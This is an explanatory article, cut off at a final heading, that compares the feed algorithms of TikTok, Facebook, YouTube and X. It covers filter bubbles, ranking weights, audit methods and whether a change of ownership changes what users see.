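# TikTok and US social media feeds compared: filter bubbles, engagement ranking and whether ownership matters

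## What filter bubbles, polarisation and an effect of ownership mean

Social media platforms such as TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X show each user a personal stream of posts. Software called a feed algorithm chooses and orders those posts. All five platforms rely heavily on engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to watch, like, share or comment on them. The older alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. TikTok has moved furthest from this model. Its main feed, called For You, consists almost entirely of recommendations, so someone who follows nobody still gets an endless supply of videos. X also calls its algorithmic feed For You, but its users can switch to a chronological one.

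Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google owns YouTube. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. He merged it into his AI company, xAI, in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, as Social Media Today reported. TikTok, by contrast, belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company. Congress passed a law in 2024 to ban the app in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. Since 22 January 2026, a majority non-Chinese-owned company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC ("the joint venture"), has run the US feed. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), ByteDance kept a stake of nearly 20% and licenses the algorithm to the joint venture.

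Researchers often ask whether these feeds polarise users or reinforce their existing preferences, and whether it matters which company or country controls a feed. Both questions are harder to test than they look, partly because their key terms are loosely defined.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

The activist Eli Pariser made "filter bubble" famous with a 2011 book of that name. Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* that Pariser used the term for several worries: fewer chance discoveries, people indoctrinated with their own ideas, and gossip crowding out news. Anyone who wanted to measure a bubble had to pick one. Albert and colleagues coded 40 empirical studies and found that some measured the variety of what a system recommended, some the variety of what users clicked or watched, and some whether users' preferences hardened over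 time. Since the studies measured different things, it is unsurprising that their results disagree.

A filter bubble is a feed that personalisation has narrowed until the user rarely meets other views or subjects. The computer scientist Lien Michiels and colleagues proposed a measurable definition, which *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) quotes: a fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, along any dimension, that results from the choices of those with a stake in the recommendations. This covers a feed that has narrowed to football as well as one that has narrowed to a single party's talking points. An echo chamber, by contrast, is a social arrangement in which like-minded people keep talking to and reinforcing each other, and it can form without an algorithm, for example in a group chat.

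A feed has a partisan skew if it systematically delivers more content favouring one party than the other. Content that favours the user's own party is co-partisan, and content that favours the other party is cross-partisan. Attacks on one party count as favouring the other, so Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, classed an anti-Democratic video shown to a Democratic account as cross-partisan. They gave each account a score from −1 to +1, calculated as the share of its political videos that favoured Republicans minus the share that favoured Democrats. Detecting skew requires comparing the scores of Democratic and Republican accounts, because a feed that shows all users mostly their own side's content does not favour either party, even though each account's score leans one way.

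The other two outcomes concern what people think and feel. Issue attitudes are opinions on policies and current events, as distinct from party loyalty or dislike of opponents. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it by having survey respondents rate both parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then subtracting the other party's rating from that of the respondent's own party.

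The example of Dana, an invented user, shows how each of the four can happen alone. Of every 100 videos in her feed, 20 are about politics, of which 12 favour Democrats and 8 favour Republicans. Dana is a Democrat, and she rates Democrats at 75 degrees and Republicans at 30, a gap of 45.

Suppose Dana starts watching baking videos to the end, and a month later 95 of every 100 videos in her feed are about baking. She is in a narrow filter bubble, but a Republican who liked baking would have much the same feed, and Dana's opinions haven't changed.

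Or suppose Dana's feed stays the same, while a Republican with the same habits gets 16 political videos favouring his party and 4 favouring hers. Her score is −0.2 and his is +0.6, so the feed leans Republican. Dana could not discover this skew by looking at her own feed.

A single video about rent control might change her mind on rent control. She still votes Democratic and gives the same thermometer ratings, so only her attitude on one issue has changed. Finally, the 8 Republican videos might turn nastier, showing people jeering at voters like her instead of candidates talking about tax. The feed's variety and partisan balance stay the same, as do her views on every policy. But she now rates Republicans at 20 degrees, and the gap between her ratings of the two parties has grown to 55.

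Experiments have found something like the last two cases. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to different feeds, and the University of St.Gallen's summary reports strong effects on opinions about current policy issues but none on self-reported partisanship. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how many hostile political posts people saw on X for a week, and feelings towards the other party shifted by a little over two degrees.

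A ten-degree gap in thermometer readings in one survey need not equal a ten-degree gap in another, because surveys can ask about different people. Piccardi and colleagues asked about people of the opposing party. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* uses ratings of six named politicians, including Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues (2026) observe in *The evolving study of political polarization* that people often dislike the other side's politicians more than its voters.

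A feed can persuade people without polarising them. If it moves Democrats and Republicans alike five points towards the same position on tariffs, the parties are as far apart as before. Erdogan and colleagues also describe partisan sorting, in which voters choose the party that matches beliefs they already hold. This makes the parties look further apart in polls even though nobody has become more extreme. A rise in measured polarisation during the years when feeds spread is therefore weak evidence that feeds caused it.

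Research has to establish how far one outcome leads to another. *Consensus or conflict?* (Sadiq and Shukla, 2026) reviews 60 studies of recommender systems published between 2020 and 2025. It finds more evidence, and more direct evidence, that these systems change what people see than that they change what people think.

### Why a feed becomes one-sided

Suppose Dana's feed does fill up with one party's politics. There are three rival accounts of how that happened.

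The first explanation is that she chose it. People seek out material they agree with (researchers call this selective exposure), and a feed that follows her taste only reflects those choices. The second is that the algorithm pushed it, either by showing her more partisan material than her own choices would have or by favouring one side whatever she did. The third is that the platform has more videos favouring one side. If 60 of every 100 political videos on a platform favour Republicans, an algorithm that picked among them without regard to party would give everyone a feed that was 60% Republican.

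Engagement ranking makes it hard to separate a user's choices from the algorithm's effects, because what she does today influences what she sees tomorrow. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* reports that Democrats on X tend to confront posts they object to by replying to them. The algorithm may learn from those replies and show them more such posts. If so, their behaviour helps produce a feed full of things they dislike, and it is unclear whether they chose it. This mechanism still needs a causal test, according to the paper.

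A new owner can change the ranking rules, but if a feed is one-sided because of its users' tastes or what its creators post, much of that one-sidedness will remain after the sale.

### What each kind of study can show

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run fake accounts with scripted behaviour and record what the platform shows them. The attraction is control. Two accounts can behave identically except in one respect, so a difference between their feeds (beyond chance) comes from that one respect. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, write the target as a difference between two averages:

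Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Y is some property of the feed, such as the share of toxic posts. π is the account's behaviour, and s is something the platform can observe about the account, such as a declared age of 55 or 25. The age changes while behaviour stays fixed, which is nearly impossible with real people because 55-year-olds and 25-year-olds also watch different things.

A script that watches every Democratic video to the end does not behave much like a person, and *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of Twitter, warns that findings from fake accounts may not hold for human users. Morosini and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by giving 1,120 accounts on X to AI agents, each with a persona built from census and survey data, which chose what to like and whom to follow. Their behaviour is less mechanical than a script's, but it is still a language model's imitation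 of such a person. Fake accounts, scripted or not, also have no political opinions to change, so audits that use them can reveal a filter bubble or a partisan skew but not an effect on attitudes.

In data donation, users give researchers their own viewing records. These show what real people saw, which audits cannot do. *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024) lists practical problems, including the difficulty of recruiting enough participants and the risk that platforms may not cooperate. A more fundamental problem is that years of users' own clicks have shaped the records they donate, so researchers cannot separate users' tastes from the effect of the ranking using the records alone.

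A randomised experiment assigns people to different feeds by chance, so a later difference in attitudes between the groups is evidence that the feed caused it. Neither of the other methods can provide this kind of evidence. Platforms are best placed to run such experiments but rarely let outsiders run them. Piccardi and colleagues ran one without X's help, using a browser extension that reordered posts on the site as 1,256 consenting participants scrolled, but their intervention lasted only seven days. Such experiments also change the feeds of a few people while their friends, their newspapers and the politicians they follow carry on as before, so the experiments can miss effects that build slowly or act on a whole society at once.

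A study with a very large dataset can still mislead if its design is weak. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) recorded the view counts of political videos every hour for most of April 2026, which gave them 556,946 observations. Pooled together, these seemed to prove that TikTok gave one side of certain disputes less reach. The calculated odds of so large a gap arising by chance were below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. But the observations came from only 67 accounts, and repeated readings of the same video are not independent. When Ibrahim and Girmay compared accounts instead and allowed for differences in account size and language, no gap remained.

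### What would count as an ownership effect

An ownership effect is a difference in what a feed shows or does that is caused by who controls it rather than by its design, audience or supply of posts. If short videos allow TikTok to learn a user's tastes faster than Facebook can, the difference comes from the format and would remain under an American owner. If an owner orders engineers to suppress a subject, or staff suppress it unasked because they know what the owner would like, that is an ownership effect.

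The ideal test would be to run one platform under two owners at once, with the same users and posts. Researchers can't do that or assign owners at random, so they have three substitutes.

One way to look for an effect of ownership is to compare platforms at a single moment, for example by counting posts on a sensitive subject on TikTok and on Instagram. But the platforms also differ in nearly every other way. Ibrahim and Girmay criticise a widely circulated 2023 report from the Network Contagion Research Institute for overlooking this. The report compared hashtag totals on the two apps and took the lopsided ratios as a sign of likely suppression, without adjusting for the age of each platform, the countries where each was available or who used it.

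Another approach is to follow one platform before and after a change of owner. This holds the design and much of the audience steady, at least at first. But feeds also change for other reasons. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* cites the political scientist Kevin Munger's point that the logic of algorithms changes from day to day. Elections, wars and departing users also alter feeds. Checking whether rival platforms shifted at the same time helps, since a change that also appears on Instagram probably has little to do with who owns TikTok. The method also needs a good measurement from before the sale that others can repeat. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, lists low reproducibility and short-lived results among the general weaknesses of algorithm audits.

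The last approach is to look for a skew that engagement does not explain. If Republican videos attract more likes and comments, engagement ranking will spread them further under any owner. So researchers estimate how much skew engagement alone would produce and compare that with the skew they measured. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues built 48 such models for TikTok, and the Republican-leaning skew they had measured was substantially larger than the models predicted. However, outsiders see only public counts, such as likes, comments, plays and followers, and TikTok's private measures of engagement might explain the rest of the skew. Even if they don't, the unexplained skew could come from a deliberate instruction, an accident of the ranking rules or the supply of videos, and Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data.

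## How TikTok, Facebook, YouTube and X rank what users see

TikTok, Facebook, YouTube and X each hold far more posts than anyone could look at, so each must pick a few dozen when a user opens the app. They all do this in much the same way. Software gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user would respond to each one, turns the predictions into a score, removes posts that break some rule and shows the rest roughly in order of score. The user's response is then used to make later predictions. The platforms differ mainly in which responses they count and how much weight they give each one.

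### From millions of posts to one screen

X has published the most about its feed, so it makes the best example. When a user named Dana opens X, one part of the system fetches recent posts from the accounts she follows, and another looks for posts by strangers. According to the documentation that X (2026) released with its code in May, a neural network converts Dana's history of likes, replies and other actions into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for every post. The posts whose numbers best match hers become candidates. Fortune (2023) described a similar step at Twitter, called "candidate sourcing". *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code X released in August 2026, puts the pool of candidates for one request at a few thousand posts.

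The system then discards duplicates, posts Dana has already seen, and posts that come from accounts she has blocked or contain words she has muted. For each remaining post, a larger network adapted from xAI's Grok language model separately estimates how likely she is to like it, reply to it, repost it, follow or mute its author, report it, or take other actions. Twitter's algorithm made ten such predictions in April 2023 (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*), and by August 2026 the number was about sixty.

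Next the system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and makes some adjustments. If one author has several candidate posts, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%. Posts from accounts Dana doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. The top 50 go through a last check for spam, violence and similar problems, and 35 reach her screen. This check is stricter for posts from accounts she doesn't follow, so X can keep showing a post to its author's followers without recommending it to anyone else.

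Dana's new likes and replies are added to the history that the network uses to make predictions, so its predictions for her can change the next time her app requests posts, even without retraining. Engineers also retrain the network on her behaviour and everyone else's, which changes the predictions for other people too.

### The scoring formula

With small variations, the ranking step on all four platforms comes down to one sum:

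score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on this post, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. For something measured in seconds, such as watch time, P is the expected number of seconds instead. The probabilities differ from user to user, but the weights are mostly the same for everyone.

Suppose a platform is choosing which of two videos to put at the top of Dana's feed. One shows someone making bread, and the other is an argument about rent control. She is more likely to enjoy the bread video but more likely to comment on the argument. In this invented example, a like always has a weight of 1.

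| | Bread | Rent control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Dana likes it | 10% | 4% |
| Chance that she comments | 1% | 5% |
| Expected watch time | 20 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Score with weights of 2 per comment, 0.01 per second | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Score with weights of 5 per comment, 0.01 per second | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Score with weights of 5 per comment, 0.04 per second | 0.95 | 0.89 |

With the first set of weights, the bread video scores 0.10 for likes, 0.02 for comments and 0.20 for watch time, and narrowly wins. Once the weight on comments passes 2.75, the rent-control video overtakes it. Raising the weight on watch time puts the bread video back on top. Only the weights have changed, and nobody at the company has expressed a view on rent control. But if political arguments attract more comments than baking does, raising the weight on comments makes everyone's feed more political.

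### What the companies have disclosed

Facebook made almost exactly this change in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people, over passive reading and watching. The Wall Street Journal published the point system in September 2021, using internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had copied. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30, with multipliers that depended on how close the two people were. In the same documents, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage in their posts because it now spread further.

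Facebook kept adjusting the point values. The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that an angry emoji counted as much as five likes in 2017 and that Facebook had cut its weight to zero by September 2020. The 2018 points are therefore a poor guide to the feed today. Since 2023 Meta has published "system cards" for Facebook and Instagram, which describe the kinds of signal its models use but leave out the weights.

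YouTube made a similar change earlier, in 2012, when it switched its recommendations from maximizing views to maximizing watch time. The old system rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, because a click counted even if the viewer left after five seconds. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, describes a system that narrowed millions of videos to hundreds and ranked those by expected watch time.

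Long viewing isn't proof of satisfaction either, so YouTube also asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in a 2021 blog post that only ratings of four or five count towards what the company calls "valued watch time". Few people fill in the surveys, so a model predicts how everyone else would have answered. Goodrow did not disclose how heavily the predicted ratings are weighted relative to raw watch time, so it is unclear how much the surveys affect rankings. Milli and colleagues judge that platforms across the industry still make little use of what users say they want, partly because survey answers are much scarcer than clicks.

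TikTok published its first explanation of the For You feed in June 2020, according to Tubefilter's *In A First, TikTok Lifts Veil On Inner-Workings Of #ForYou Page Algorithm* (2020). In a version dated November 2023, TikTok (2023) lists three groups of signals: what users do, details of the video such as captions and sounds, and device and account settings, which count for less. TikTok treats finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest and being in the same country as the creator as a weak one. It gives no numbers, but says that an account's follower count and past successes are not direct factors.

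A leaked internal document, which the New York Times described in December 2021, came closer to a formula. TikTok's engineering team in Beijing had written it for nontechnical colleagues, as *What Makes TikTok Tick* explains. The formula has four terms, with V standing for the weight:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

This is the same general sum, with E as the expected playing time. The document described it as a simplification and gave no values for the V terms, so the leak showed which actions counted in 2021 but not how much each one counted. TechRadar's *TikTok secret algorithm is a big 'Duh!'* called the stated aims of keeping users on the app and bringing them back "insanely obvious". TikTok's current help page still describes a prediction score for how likely a user is to interact with a video. The structure is probably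 still in use, but the current weights are not known outside the company.

X is the exception in that it has published ranking code. It first did so as Twitter on 31 March 2023, though Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the release highly redacted and incomplete. According to the personal newsletter helloai, the weights from that period included about −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. X published a rebuilt system on 20 January 2026, and PPC Land quotes Musk's promise to repeat the release every four weeks. The January version also lacked the weights, which followed on 13 August. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security news site.

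| Predicted action | Weight on X, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

X's weights apply to the predicted probability of each action, not to counts of what people have already done. Some users divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X's developers added a note to the code explaining that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. Reports therefore need a very large weight to have a noticeable effect. If Dana has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

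The figures have since changed. By early December 2026, a like was worth 0.708 and "not interested" −55.72, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who follows each release. The penalty for "not interested" grew in absolute terms, as Mick says, but fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes in August to about 79. Musk also announced two changes in October meant to make the feed depend less on likes, reposts and replies, as Tom's Guide reported in *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

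Even X's disclosure is incomplete. Outsiders can now read that a reply is worth 5, but they cannot calculate X's estimate of how likely Dana is to reply, because it depends on a model trained on private user data. The August release supplies synthetic data for experiments instead. Some settings are also missing, so Mick could not confirm whether X had switched on a new rule that removes reply points from posts that solicit replies.

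### What sets TikTok apart

Judging by the leaked formula, TikTok's scoring is quite ordinary. Most experts doubt that TikTok has made any unknown advance in machine learning, according to the technology writer Eugene Wei, whose view is reported in the magazine Screenshot. He also says that the data used to train an algorithm matter as much as the algorithm. In this view, TikTok's advantage is how the app collects those data.

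Common Sense Media's *Recommended Content in TikTok* points out that TikTok began as an entertainment app rather than a way to keep up with people. Facebook and Twitter started from a list of friends or followed accounts, and their algorithms sorted what those accounts posted. TikTok asks new users to pick interests, such as pets or travel, or starts them with popular videos, and adjusts from there. Netsafe's user guide, *Control your scroll on TikTok*, lists "content enjoyed by others with shared interests" among the signals, so TikTok can infer what a user might like from what similar users enjoy.

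TikTok's screen layout also helps, because it shows one video at a time. Dana either keeps watching or swipes, and both are evidence of what interests her. In an hour of 20-second videos, she would react to 180 of them without pressing like. On a page of several posts, the platform can't be sure which one she is looking at, and she may ignore a post because she hasn't noticed it. A text feed therefore gets much less information from passive behaviour. X does count the time Dana spends on a post, but at 0.004 per second in the August code, she would need to linger for 125 seconds to add as much to the score as a like predicted with certainty.

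*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a paper by ByteDance engineers, is the best technical evidence of how fast TikTok's system uses this information. It describes a recommendation system that keeps training while people are using it. When a user clicks or likes something, the system combines that action with the information behind the recommendation to form a new training example. About every minute, it copies the changed parts of the model, mainly those that represent particular users and items, to the version that serves recommendations. It updates the parts shared by everyone once a day because they change more slowly.

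Liu and colleagues measured the benefit using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random clicked item above a random unclicked one. On a public dataset of advertising clicks, the model scored 79.66% when updated every five hours and 79.80% when updated every 30 minutes, compared with about 79.4% without continuous training. The gains were far larger in a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where continuous training improved AUC by 14 to 18% over the ordinary method.

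These results support the idea that fresh feedback helps, but neither test involved choosing videos for a feed. The paper mentions short-video ranking as a use for such systems, yet the only product it names is BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance sells to other businesses. A feed can also react quickly without continuous retraining. X's network takes the user's latest actions as input each time it ranks posts, and TikTok may do something similar.

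TikTok's rivals have copied its full-screen stream of recommended short videos. Instagram introduced Reels in 2020, and YouTube began testing Shorts the same year. Recommendations have also spread beyond the video tab. In a November 2025 antitrust ruling, Judge James Boasberg found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. YouTube's home page still offers a choice of thumbnails, and many people reach long videos through searches and subscriptions. X has kept more of the older design. It recommends many posts by strangers, but it gathers posts from followed accounts separately and gives original posts from those accounts an advantage in the ranking.

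### How a slight preference can become a narrow feed

All of these systems train on users' responses to posts the systems chose to show, which can create a feedback loop. A small model shows how this loop works.

Suppose 10 of every 100 videos in Dana's feed are about baking. She finishes 60% of the baking videos and 50% of the others, which is a mild preference. Suppose also that the feed sets the share of baking in each new batch equal to its share of the videos she finished in the last one. In the first batch she finishes 6 baking videos and 45 others. Baking makes up 6 of the 51, or 11.8%, so the next batch contains slightly more of it. If b is the share of baking in one batch, its share in the next is

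b′ = 0.6b / (0.6b + 0.5(1 − b))

With each batch, the ratio of baking videos to other videos is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. Dana's taste never changes, but the 20% advantage compounds, so after 20 batches about four videos in five are about baking.

Suppose the platform reserves a fifth of every batch for videos it picks without regard to Dana's history, which engineers call exploration. A tenth of these reserved videos are about baking. They reduce baking's share of each batch and give Dana a chance to finish a video about something else, which the system then takes into account.

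| Batches after the first | Baking share, no exploration | Baking share, one-fifth exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 41% | 20% |
| 20 | 81% | 23% |
| 30 | 96% | 24% |

With exploration, the share of baking videos settles at about 24%. If the platform reserved only a tenth of each batch for exploration, the share would level off at about 51%, and with a twentieth, at about 74%. The same arithmetic applies if the preferred videos are about one party's politics.

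Real feeds are more complicated than this model. Dana may get bored of bread or look for something else, and a platform that wants her to return has reason to notice. The model also assumes that the feed follows her past behaviour exactly, which no platform claims to do. It shows that a feed can narrow sharply even when the user's preference is weak, but measuring how much a particular feed narrows requires data from that feed.

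TikTok acknowledges this risk, which it calls a "filter bubble". It says it generally avoids showing two videos in a row by the same creator or with the same sound, and deliberately includes some videos unrelated to a user's known interests. It does not disclose how many unrelated videos it includes, and that number made the difference in the example. Avoiding repeated creators does little by itself, since a feed can show 50 baking videos by 50 different bakers.

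X's code contains two measures of this kind. One reorders high-scoring posts to separate those that are too similar. The other can lift a little-seen post to around 15th or 16th place in the feed. In August, authors needed fewer than 1,000 followers to qualify. By December, according to Mick, the limit was 50,000 and the viewer had to read the post's language. The second measure mainly helps new authors find an audience. It picks from posts that are already candidates for Dana's feed, so it may show her unfamiliar bakers more often than unfamiliar subjects.

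### What an owner can change

Changing the ranking weights is the simplest way for an owner to influence what users see. Raising a single weight can alter millions of feeds within hours. Facebook's experience in 2018 suggests that a change made for reasons unrelated to politics can still have political effects.

Training data also shape what a feed favours, but less visibly than code. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the computational social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argued in January 2026 that a political slant no longer needs to appear in X's code. If angry posts attract the most replies, a model trained on replies will favour them without any instruction from Musk. Wiedemann inferred this from how such models learn and did not test X's model. By this argument, reading the code is not enough to detect a slant, and the choice of training data matters when a feed changes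 owners. TikTok's US algorithm, for example, is due to be retrained on American users' data (Sifaoui, *The TikTok saga*, 2026).

An owner also decides what the filters remove. X labels posts for spam, violent speech, hateful abuse and many other things. One label, for breaches of its civic integrity rules, can confine a post to its author's own page, and another is reserved for emergencies. The August code includes a filter for complying with Brazilian law during the country's 2026 elections. Most platforms need such rules, but someone has to decide what counts as a breach, and the person who posted may never learn of the decision. Social Media Today reported that X has begun a trial that lets some users download the labels on their posts.

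Account boosts favour particular people whatever they post. In the 2023 code, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. According to an analysis by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the effect on reach could be smaller or larger than the multiplier. A higher score may move a tweet up one place or fifty, depending on its competition, and the extra views can bring responses that raise its later scores. Only Twitter could measure the effect.

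Finally, staff can bypass the ranking and promote a post by hand. Forbes reported in January 2023 that TikTok and ByteDance employees did this, calling it "heating". They pushed chosen videos into For You feeds until the videos reached a target number of views. According to an internal document, heated videos accounted for around 1 to 2% of all daily video views. TikTok used heating to attract creators and brands, but some employees misused it, for instance to promote the accounts of people they knew. Forbes did not show that anyone had used it for politics.

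Subtracting the skew that engagement explains will reveal some of these forms of owner influence better than others. If an owner boosts one party's accounts, their posts should spread more widely than engagement explains. A change in weights may leave no such gap, because an owner who makes comments or viewing time count for more is favouring posts that really do attract more comments or longer viewing. Heating is hard to classify. At first the video has far more views than its likes would justify, but once staff have put it in front of a million people, many of them will like it and share it, and those likes can't be told apart from any others in the public counts.

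## How quickly TikTok narrows a feed to what a user has watched

In the baking example, Dana's feed copied her past behaviour exactly. Researchers have used fake accounts and viewing records donated by real users to measure how closely TikTok's For You feed follows past behaviour. TikTok usually picks up a strong interest within an hour or so of viewing. The share of the feed that interest then fills varies by user and subject.

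### The first thousand videos

The best-known estimate comes from *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), which used viewing histories donated by 347 people who had requested their data from TikTok under European privacy law. The researchers kept the 220 people with at least 1,000 recommended videos and checked whether each person's earlier activity could explain why each video was recommended. A video counted as personalised if, for example, it shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end, or had the same creator as any of those 50.

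Slightly over half of the videos met the test. But popular hashtags turn up everywhere, so some unrelated videos meet it by accident. To find out how many, Vombatkere and colleagues shuffled the videos between users, which breaks any link between a feed and its user's behaviour. About 20% still passed. Subtracting that fifth from the original half leaves 30%, so they put the true figure between 30% and 50%. A little algebra gives a figure inside that range. If p is the truly personalised share, and a fifth of the other videos pass by accident, then

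p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5

which makes p about 38%.

Among the 40 users with the most personalised feeds, 74% of videos passed the test, compared with 31% among the 40 with the least personalised. The first group had liked 14% of their videos and the second 3%. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that liking and following drive personalisation, but their method partly builds in that result, because someone who never likes anything can't receive a video that matches an earlier like.

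Fake accounts avoid this problem because the researchers choose the interest in advance. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran accounts assigned an interest in video games, food or both. A language model checked each video's description and hashtags, and if they matched the interest, the account rewatched the video, liked it and followed its creator. Matching videos suddenly became more common after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food, or about 22 and 47 minutes at 20 seconds a video.

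Over the whole experiment, 67% of the gaming accounts' videos were about games and 52% of the food accounts' were about food. The next video was about gaming 68% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after any other, so the matching videos didn't arrive in long unbroken runs. Accounts that liked both subjects and treated them identically got far more gaming than food, roughly 49% to 18%. As a feed filled with matching videos, those videos tended to have fewer likes, so the accounts saw less of what was popular with everyone.

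These shares are higher than the estimate for real users, partly because few people stick to one topic as consistently as a scripted account. The two studies also measure different things, and TikTok changes its system often. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), the results of such audits are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding about how quickly feeds narrow.

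### Why politics lasted and climate change didn't

Games and food are popular and uncontroversial. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, March 2026) examined divisive subjects instead. The researchers ran 68 accounts through servers in the United States, 64 in September 2025 and four in January 2026. They assigned each of the 64 one side of one subject (the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics). These accounts also watched cooking videos as a neutral comparison.

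To give each account a history, Pecher and colleagues had it search for its subject, then watch, like and bookmark 25 videos that took its side. After a day's pause, the account scrolled through the For You feed for up to an hour a day for 15 days. The researchers used GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to classify each video's subject and side from its description and a transcript of its sound. On a test set labelled by people, the model classified the subject correctly at least 95% of the time and the side at least 90%. The account finished, liked and bookmarked cooking videos and any video that matched its subject and side, and skipped everything else after a second or two.

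The researchers measured "drift", a gradual change in the make-up of the feed, in half-hour blocks. They tracked the share of all videos that matched either of the account's interests. They also tracked the balance between the divisive subject and cooking, on a scale from +1 (only the subject) to −1 (only cooking), and the balance between the two sides of the subject, on a similar scale.

For 32 of the accounts, the starting history contained no cooking at all. Their feeds went in very different directions.

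| Subject | Videos on the subject (eight accounts, 15 days) | Course of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | Rose quickly, then held steady beside about 25% cooking |
| Flat earth | 735 | Grew at first, then fell behind cooking after five days |
| Vaccination | 126 | A few early on, with cooking taking over towards the end |
| Climate change | 6 | Almost none at any point |

US politics is the clearest case of reinforcement. After the first day, videos that matched the accounts' interests rose to between 60% and 80% of the feed, and the balance between politics and cooking barely changed for the rest of the two weeks. The share of matching videos fell to about 20% towards the end of the third and sixth days, then recovered each time. Pecher and colleagues interpret these dips as TikTok testing for other interests.

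By contrast, TikTok showed few videos on climate change or vaccination, even to accounts that had just watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos on the subject. Accounts with an anti-vaccine history saw an average of two vaccine videos in 15 days. Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses subjects prone to misinformation. They point out that hashtags on vaccines and on US politics are about equally popular, at 20 to 30 million uses, so popularity alone shouldn't produce such a gap. But hashtag totals are only a rough guide to how many suitable videos TikTok had to offer in those two weeks. The accounts also liked and bookmarked every recipe they came across, so a person who cared about vaccines and skipped the recipes might have had a different feed.

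The other 32 accounts started with 25 cooking videos as well as 25 on their divisive subject. Cooking videos came to dominate the feeds in all four groups, and even the politics accounts saw little politics. After three days, the researchers had the accounts search for and watch another 25 videos on their subject, which made almost no difference. The politics accounts in both halves of the study followed the same rules once they were scrolling. They differed mainly in their history before that point, and the effect was still visible two weeks later. The test was small, with eight accounts in each group, but it suggests that a feed's early history can affect it for a long time.

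Even in the narrowest of these feeds, about a fifth of the videos didn't match the account's interest. In the feedback-loop model, the matching share levels off slightly above 80% if the account finishes only matching videos and the platform picks a fifth of each batch without regard to history. This doesn't prove that TikTok sets aside a fifth of each batch, because some of the unrelated videos may be wrong guesses about what the account would like.

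Pecher and colleagues found no sign that the feed pushed accounts towards the other side, or more strongly towards their own side over time. Politics accounts saw mostly the side they had started with, to about the same degree on the left and the right. The four accounts from January 2026 started with an equal mix of both sides. Their feeds leaned left from the beginning, and over nine days the balance moved from about −0.7 to −0.8, where −1 would mean only left-leaning videos. The researchers suggest that month's news may be the reason, but four accounts are too few to be sure.

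### The same comments in a different order

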